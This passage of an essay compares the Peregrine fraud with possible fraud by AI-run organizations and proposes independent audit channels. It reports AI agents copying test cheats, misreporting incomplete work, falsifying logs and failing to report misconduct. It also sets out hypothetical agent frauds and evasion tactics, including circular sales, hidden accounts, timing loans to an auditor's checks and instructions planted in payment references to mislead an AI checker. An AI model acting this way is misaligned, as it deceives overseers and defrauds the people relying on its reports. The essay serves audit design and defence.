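These results are limited because about four fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, every task was a programming problem, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. When agents in the largest networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a teammate's accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's,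 so a model's good record in one setting may not hold in another.

According to tbreak, about 24 percent of DeepMind's agents objected by checking the false proofs, warning others, refusing to take part or filing complaints, but they had no means of stopping the misconduct. In another case, involving a swarm of OpenAI agents, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the misconduct.

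### Wasendorf compared with an AI-run organization

| | Wasendorf at Peregrine | An AI-run organization |
|---|---|---|
| Who produces the false record | One man, in secret | Possibly many agents, each adding a little |
| Time per forged statement | A few hours | Seconds |
| Who might notice | Honest staff who never saw the real statements | Agents that may share the same fault |
| Agreement among the records | Nearly perfect for almost twenty years | Often poor in current studies |

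Wasendorf had to do all the forging himself because any helper was a possible witness. That limited what he could fake and left one person who knew everything and could confess. In an AI-run organization, a purchasing agent might record goods that never arrived, and a bookkeeping agent might copy the entry into the accounts without checking it. A reporting agent could then describe the stock as fully verified. Investigators might find no single agent that had set out to hide a loss and no signed statement explaining what happened.

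Nearly twenty years of monthly statements comes to about 230. At three hours each, Wasendorf would have spent some 690 hours forging them, while an AI system that took ten seconds per statement would need under 40 minutes. Time did not limit Wasendorf, though, since he managed the work in his spare time. The greater danger is that a fast forger can also write the invoices, e-mails and customer records to match the statements.

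AI agents have so far been bad at making records match. Most of the papers to which Lee and colleagues gave failing marks contradicted the agents' own files, while Wasendorf's counterfeits agreed with Peregrine's ledger month after month. This makes the agents' overstatements easier to catch than his fraud, at least for a checker who can see the files, but future models may be better at keeping their records consistent.

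The value of honest staff depends on how independently they think. Suppose each of ten accountants has a 5 percent chance of spotting a false record and reporting it. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40 percent.

If ten copies of one model always reach the same conclusion from the same documents, the chance stays at 5 percent. Real copies fall in between, since some of Vaid's agents refused to cheat where others running the same model cheated. Project Vend provides a small example of two copies missing the same problem. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and Cash, which ran on the same model, were both ready to accept it until another employee told them that US law has banned onion futures since 1958.

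Even so, the comparison makes Peregrine look better than it was, since none of its 241 employees exposed Wasendorf. More independent minds would have helped little while they all looked at the same forged bank statement. An AI-run organization whose agents all read the same false ledger would have this problem in addition to the agents' shared blind spots.

### Logs, reruns and tests in advance

In some ways an AI-run organization would be easier to investigate than Peregrine was, because AI agents can leave records of their work. Smyth and colleagues could say exactly which files an agent had read, Epoch's researchers found the remark about fishing in a transcript, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues could trace a number to the run that produced it. Wasendorf left no such record of his work with the scanner, and the NFA's examiners had no account of it until he confessed.

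Agents do not always misreport their work. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a Nature report, describes a trial by Sayash Kapoor's team at Princeton. The team gave a system built on Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of computing for each of two research questions. The system caught its own fabrications and did not exploit loopholes, but the human authors who had worked on the same questions gave one of its papers two points out of six and the other one point.

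Anyone can also run the same agent on the same task many times, which is impossible with an employee. If an agent overclaims in 36 percent of runs, as the average model did in Smyth's tests, twenty trials will almost certainly reveal it. But if an agent falsifies one report in a thousand, twenty trials have only a 2 percent chance of catching it, and an organization that files 5,000 reports a year should expect about five false ones.

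Advance tests also have to resemble the job. An examiner who tested Vaid's main model on its own would have seen it cheat 7 percent of the time, and might have approved it for a team in which it cheated 94 percent of the time. Fixes can also fail to carry over to other models and tasks. OpenAI had trained an earlier model to admit failure on impossible tasks, yet in Smyth's tests its later GPT-5.6 models misled the user in 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews.

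Logs are the strongest of these advantages, but their value depends on who keeps them. If the organization stores its own, they are another record that the reporter controls, as Peregrine's ledger was, and the OpenAI incident shows that agents can falsify them. Logs also cover only the agent's side of a transaction. A complete and accurate log of Project Vend would show Claudius giving a customer account details for payment, but only Venmo could confirm whether that account existed and whether anyone had paid money into it.

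## Channels that bypass the reporter in an AI-run organization

Claudius could not rewrite Venmo's records, but those records help an auditor only if they reach her unaltered. She needs a channel that bypasses the reporter, meaning a route from the record holder to the checker that the reporter cannot alter, redirect or close. Futures brokers' banks have reported through such a channel every business day since 2013. No regulator seems to require AI-run organizations to have one, so anyone designing one has to infer most of the design from earlier failures.

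### Seven requirements drawn from past failures

1. The checker finds the record holder's address independently. Peregrine's auditor got it from the firm's staff and the NFA got it from a forged letter, so both wrote to Wasendorf's post office box.
2. The organization consents once, at the start, and cannot withdraw. Wasendorf had to approve the electronic confirmation of 2012 and held it up for a week or more.
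3. The record holder answers the checker directly. Citadelle, the Singapore trustee, sent its second answer about the €150 million to Wirecard.
4. The list of accounts comes from the record holder's side. Parmalat listed an account in New York that did not exist, and a company can just as easily leave out one that does.
5. Reports arrive regularly. The NFA confirmed balances once a year, so a broker could have emptied an account the month after.
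6. Conflicting answers trigger a fresh query to the record holder. In 2011 the NFA let a forged fax replace the bank's true answer.
7. Whoever runs the channel is independent and solvent. AlphaMetrix360 stopped collecting the banks' balances within a year, as its parent ran short of cash.

The address and the consent matter most. If the reporter controls the address the checker uses, an impostor can send the checker direct, regular and complete reports. A reporter who can withdraw consent can also close the channel once there is something to hide.

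The table compares the requirements with two sets of rules now in use.

| Requirement | Futures brokers | US company audits |
|---|---|---|
| Independent address | Partly, since the bank sends regulators its own copy of the acknowledgment letter | Yes, the auditor must make sure of it |
| Lasting consent | Yes | No, the client normally approves each request |
| Direct answer | Yes | Yes |
| Accounts listed by the record holder | No, the broker lists them | No |
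| Regular reports | Every business day | Usually once a year |
| Fresh query after a conflict | Possible, but staff also contact the broker | The auditor must do more work |
| Independent, solvent operator | CME, which holds some of the money itself | The auditor must assess any service she uses |

The record holder should also be financially sound, because a healthy bank has less reason to lie for a client, although capital doesn't guarantee honesty. The CFTC noted in its 2013 rule that, for customers who traded on foreign exchanges, a broker could use a foreign bank only if the bank had more than $1 billion of regulatory capital.

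### Why open-banking consent is too weak

Open banking is an existing channel through which an account holder can let another company read its account. The bank provides the connection, and the account holder cannot alter what the bank sends. But the law treats the connection as a service to the account holder, who can end it at will.

Under the Council of the EU's April 2026 compromise text for the new Payment Services Regulation, banks must give customers a dashboard showing which providers can read their accounts. Customers can cut off any provider at any time, free of charge. The provider must then stop reading the account and, after 48 hours, delete the data it has collected, unless the customer lets it keep the data. An AI-run company could therefore erase a provider's record of its past balances by withdrawing consent, so an auditor who relied on that provider would need her own copies.

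The dashboard also lists the dates when the provider read the account, so an agent could learn when an auditor usually checks it. If she always checks on the first Monday of the month, the agent can arrange a loan for the Friday before. And the provider may see only the accounts the customer has designated, so its access doesn't help find a hidden one.

Withdrawal of access would at least be noticeable, because the bank has to inform the provider without undue delay. A brief withdrawal would hide little, since the customer can restore access within 48 hours and the auditor could then ask for the transactions she had missed. After a permanent withdrawal, she would have only the company's own records, as Peregrine's examiners did.

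The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalized an open-banking rule in October 2024. One section, *§ 1033.421 Third party obligations*, limits each consent to a year. It also requires that revoking consent be as easy as giving it, with no cost or penalty to the consumer.

The CFPB's open banking rule would not cover a company's account. It applies only to consumers' accounts and credit cards, and a federal court in Kentucky has barred the CFPB from enforcing it, according to *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026), an article on the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor. Two companion bills in New York would extend similar rights to small businesses, but both were still in committee in June. In August the CFPB sent a revised proposal for White House review without publishing the text, according to the same blog's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review*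 (2026).

The European rules are further along. The Council adopted its position on October 29, 2026, by 27 votes to 0, Berryman reported four days later in *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). The Parliament's website still listed that position as awaited, so the regulation was not yet law. According to *Impact of PSD3* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, the regulation enters into force 20 days after official publication and applies 21 months later. If it were published in January 2027, it would apply from the autumn of 2028.

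| | CFTC's acknowledgment letter | EU regulation (agreed text) | US open-banking rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | In use | Does not apply yet | On the books, but the CFPB cannot enforce it |
| Accounts covered | Brokers' customer accounts | Payment accounts, including companies' | Consumers' accounts and credit cards |
| How long consent lasts | As long as the account | Until the customer withdraws it | A year at most |
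| What it costs to end | The broker must move the money | Nothing | Nothing |
| Data already collected | No duty to delete | Deleted unless the customer agrees otherwise | Kept only if the service still needs it |

The CFTC's letter has no clause that lets the broker withdraw its consent, though it doesn't use the word "irrevocable". It binds the successors of both the broker and the bank, and it overrides any other agreement between them where the segregation rules are concerned. The broker also agrees not to hold the bank responsible for answering a regulator whose identity the bank has checked.

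The consent lasts mainly because a broker that got its bank to cancel the letter would have to move the money to another bank that had signed the same terms.

An AI-run company could sign a similar letter with its bank and its auditor, but the bank would have little reason to agree. Brokers' banks sign because they would otherwise lose the business. For other companies, a lender or insurer could apply the pressure by making the letter a condition of its contract and treating revoking it as a default. Honest companies sometimes have to change auditors, so the letter should allow that, but the old auditor's access should end only when the new one's has started. Only the owners should be able to change bank permissions, because an agent that pays suppliers does not need the power to cut off the auditor's access.

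### Four channels

#### Bank balances and payments

A bank's ledger shows how much cash an organization has and whom it pays. The auditor would take the bank's contact details from a public register, set up the connection with the bank's staff, and receive every account's closing balance each evening. She would also read the transactions occasionally, without notice. Only the combination is new, since brokers' depositories already send daily balances and US auditors may already read accounts at the bank.

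She should count only money that the bank has collected. Under the CFTC's letter, a deposited check does not become part of the account until the bank collects the money, so a worthless check cannot raise the balance even for a few days.

A true balance can still mislead if the company borrowed the money overnight or, as at Kangde Xin, pledged it or transferred it to its parent company. The bank also doesn't know what a payment was for, so a $40,000 payment for spare parts looks the same whether or not the parts arrived.

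#### Payment processors

A payment processor takes customers' card or app payments for a shop and passes the money on. Its records show the shop's sales and refunds, and where the money went. The auditor would ask the processor itself for a daily file and check that

payouts = sales − refunds − fees − money the processor still holds.

Each payout should then appear in the bank's records. The processor could also give her a login, but should issue it to her directly, because an agent that had created the login could delete it.

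No rule seems to oblige processors to report to a merchant's auditor. Even if they do cooperate, a shop can buy its own goods with cards it controls, or record a sale in December and refund it in January. The auditor should therefore check refunds for some weeks after the period she is auditing. She also can't assume that the processor is honest, since Wirecard, which falsified its accounts, was a payment processor. Comparing the reported payouts with the bank's records protects her against a processor that reports payments it never made.

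#### Customers and suppliers

Banks and processors record money that has moved. To learn what an organization owes, or whether it delivered what it sold, the auditor has to ask the people the organization deals with. Auditors routinely do this for money customers owe.

If the company supplies the list of names, it can leave out a supplier it hasn't paid. The auditor would therefore add names from the bank's and the processor's records, look up each address herself, and ask how much is owed without showing the company's figure.

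Suppose ten of a company's 200 customers are inventions and she writes to twenty chosen at random. The chance that at least one of the ten is among them is

1 − (180/200 × 179/199 × … × 171/191) ≈ 66 percent.

The auditor then still has to recognize an invented customer. AI does the most harm at this step, because an AI-run organization could give each invented customer a website, an e-mail address and an agent to answer the telephone. Morales, the loan officer accused of posing as a company executive, would have had to take the lenders' calls one at a time. A fake history is harder to produce than a fake reply, so the auditor can check when the customer registered as a company and whether it buys from anyone else.

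Many genuine customers don't reply to confirmation requests. If an AI agent handles a customer's mail, it may agree to whatever figure the request contains, which is another reason to leave the figure out.

#### Inspection and meters

Someone has to look at goods to know that they exist. The record may come from an independent warehouse that logs what arrives and leaves, or the auditor can create it by sending an inspector to count the goods. The inspector would choose the day and the shelves, open some of the boxes, and send the count straight to the auditor. In Andon Labs' shops, people do the physical work under an AI manager's direction. An inspector who relied on those employees to show her around would see what the manager had selected, whether or not the employees knew it.

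Meters can help check reported output where goods are hard to count. If a workshop reports making 10,000 parts, and each part takes 5 kilowatt-hours, it should have used 50,000 kilowatt-hours. If the electricity company's meter recorded only 20,000, the workshop made at most 4,000 parts, unless it also has a generator. A high reading is much weaker evidence that the parts were made, because idle machines use electricity too.

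An AI-run company could inflate an auditor's stock count with old tricks, such as borrowing goods for the day or trucking them from one warehouse to the next between counts. Counting every site on the same day prevents the same goods from being counted twice. To detect borrowed goods, the auditor needs to ask the warehouse who owns them and whether a lender has a claim on them.

### A trading company and three outside records

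Take an invented company, Harbor Cycles, whose AI agents buy bicycles and sell them online. At the end of September its bank confirmed $800,000 and its warehouse confirmed 1,100 bicycles. For October the agents report that they bought 1,000 bicycles at $500 each, sold 1,200 at $800, and spent $136,000 on wages, rent and delivery. The payment processor charges 2.5 percent, or $24,000, and on October 31 it still holds $40,000 from the latest sales. If all this is true, then

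cash = $800,000 + ($960,000 − $24,000 − $40,000) − $500,000 − $136,000 = $1,060,000

stock = 1,100 + 1,000 − 1,200 = 900 bicycles.

The auditor asks the bank for the balance, the processor for the sales and the warehouse for a count. The table shows what she would receive in one case where the report is accurate and three where it is not.

| | Bank balance | Processor's sales | Bicycles in the warehouse |
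|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate report | $1,060,000 | $960,000 | 900 |
| Canceled orders counted as sales | $904,000 | $800,000 | 1,100 |
| Payouts diverted | $904,000 | $960,000 | 900 |
| Circular sales | $1,060,000 | $960,000 | 780 |

Once the auditor includes the canceled orders, all three records agree with one another but not with the report. The company sold 200 fewer bicycles than it reported, so its sales were $160,000 lower and its fees $4,000 lower. That explains the missing $156,000, and the 200 bicycles are still on the shelves. The auditor can correct the accounts without deciding whether an agent lied or miscounted, though she would want to know before trusting the next report.

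When someone diverts payouts, the bank balance is $904,000, the same as in a miscount, so an auditor couldn't tell theft from a miscount by the balance alone. Here the other two records show that the company did sell 1,200 bicycles. The processor paid out $896,000, but the bank received only $740,000. The other $156,000 went to another account, and the processor can tell the auditor which one.

The circular sales are the hardest to catch, because the bank and the processor both confirm the report to the dollar. Of the $500,000 that Harbor Cycles supposedly spent on bicycles, $160,000 went to an accomplice posing as a supplier. The accomplice used it to "buy" 200 bicycles that never left the warehouse, and the money came back as sales. The other $340,000 paid for 680 real bicycles, and real customers bought 1,000, so the warehouse should hold

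1,100 + 680 − 1,000 = 780 bicycles.

Only the count reveals the fraud. The agents could hide even this by reporting that thieves had taken 120 bicycles, which would make all three figures match. The auditor would then also have to ask the warehouse for its log, which would show 680 arrivals where the company had reported 1,000. Writing to the supposed supplier would not help, because the accomplice would confirm the sale.

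In each of the bad cases, the auditor should go back to the record holders before she asks Harbor Cycles to explain, because the agents can write a plausible explanation for any of these gaps in seconds. The NFA needed the same rule in 2011.

### If AI also runs the bank or the audit

A bank may also use AI to answer auditors, and an audit firm may use it to read the answers. If both use the same model that keeps the company's books, all three could make the same mistake.

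The basic comparison does not need AI. An ordinary program can subtract the bank's balance from the reported one, and the result will be $156,000 whatever anyone says. The program should read the bank's balance directly from the bank's ledger, without a model rewriting it along the way.

Deciding whether an explanation is good enough takes judgment. Copies of one model can miss the same false record, so the auditor should use a model from another company, and a person should settle any dispute above a set amount. This only reduces the problem, because different companies' models may still make some of the same mistakes.

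An AI checker might also follow instructions planted in the bank data, a weakness that human clerks mostly lack. Payers usually write a short reference with each payment, and the bank passes the text along. An agent could put an instruction there, such as a request to treat the payment as already verified. The reporter would then be influencing the checker through a channel that was meant to exclude it. The program that compares the figures should read only amounts, dates and account numbers, and any model that reads the references should not be able to close an alert.

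An AI-run bank could also report money it doesn't have, as a dishonest human-run bank could. If the auditor doubts a bank, she can ask the company to transfer a large part of its balance to an account at a different bank. If the money doesn't exist, it will not arrive. The transfer would also show whether the company is free to use its money, which an ordinary confirmation may not show.

### Accounts nobody knows about

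An agent that can fill in forms might open an account and never record it. The auditor can ask each bank she knows of to list all accounts in the company's name, as the standard Chinese confirmation form already does. But she can't write to every bank, and an account in someone else's name would not appear on a bank's list. A central register of accounts would close much of this gap if auditors could search it.

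The bank's records show any transfer from a known account to a hidden one, and the processor's payout records show any money it sent there, as at Harbor Cycles. The remaining danger is that customers pay the hidden account directly and the company reports neither the sale nor the money.

The auditor can look for this by placing a small order under another name and checking that the account the agent asks her to pay is on her list. Buying a snack at the right moment would have revealed the payment account that Claudius invented. A test purchase would not catch an agent that used the hidden account only for a few large customers, so she would also need to ask some large customers where they had sent their money.

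Cryptocurrency holdings are harder to verify because an agent can create a wallet without a bank checking the agent's identity. A public blockchain shows what the wallet holds but not who controls it, so the auditor has no record holder who can confirm the owner.

### What constant access costs

Before giving up its logins, the CFTC (2025) found that constant access is expensive and risky. Commissioner Johnson said the requirement had drained resources at both agencies and depositories, according to GRIP's *CFTC amends investor safeguard rules*.

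An ordinary company's bank account may be more sensitive than a broker's customer account, because its payments can reveal what each employee earns and which suppliers the company depends on. A thief who broke into an audit firm's systems could read this information for all the firm's clients at once.

Most of the benefit doesn't require that much access. A company with five accounts would generate 25 closing balances a week, which reveal no names, and the bank can send them without issuing a password that could be stolen. The auditor could request transactions for a few random days, or whenever a difference remained unexplained, and the bank could log each request. She couldn't browse for odd payments, so the sample needs to be large enough to deter a thief. Even this may cost more than it saves for a snack shop whose owners sit next to the fridge.

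### Auditors' access to AI companies' own records

The main recent proposal for outside access, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), would have independent auditors verify what leading AI developers say about safety and security. The auditors would see how a company trained its models and how it divides its computing power, read its governance records and interview its staff.

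Developers that allow such access usually negotiate a separate contract each time, and they can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. Wasendorf had similar advantages over the people who checked his accounts. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial ties, and a body modeled on the PCAOB to oversee the auditors. They also want to explore ways of paying auditors that reduce their dependence on the companies they audit.

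One proposal for auditing AI developers defines four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and auditors at that level still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second level, which the proposal recommends as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter. The proposal describes the top two levels as not yet feasible and calls for research and trials.

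Several of their ideas fit the lessons of Peregrine. Automated monitoring would continue between full audits, and a finding would lapse once its main assumptions no longer held. Only a few members of the audit team could read sensitive material, at the company's offices and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having AI summarize material too sensitive to share. That would protect the company well, but the auditor would depend on a summary she couldn't check, so she should at least choose the model and run it herself.

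But the company keeps most of the records on their list. An examiner with complete access to Peregrine's files in 2011 would have found forged statements and ledgers that matched them. Deep access does not bypass the reporter, though it makes a developer's records harder to falsify, particularly if logs arrive as the work happens.

An auditor could check some claims with an outsider. A developer that rents its computers could authorize the cloud company to report directly to her how many chips the developer used each day. A developer with its own data center could have the electricity company report its power use. If the developer said it had trained no large model in June, but its chips had run at full load all month, she would have a reason to ask more. The reports would not show whether the chips had been training a new model or answering customers' questions.
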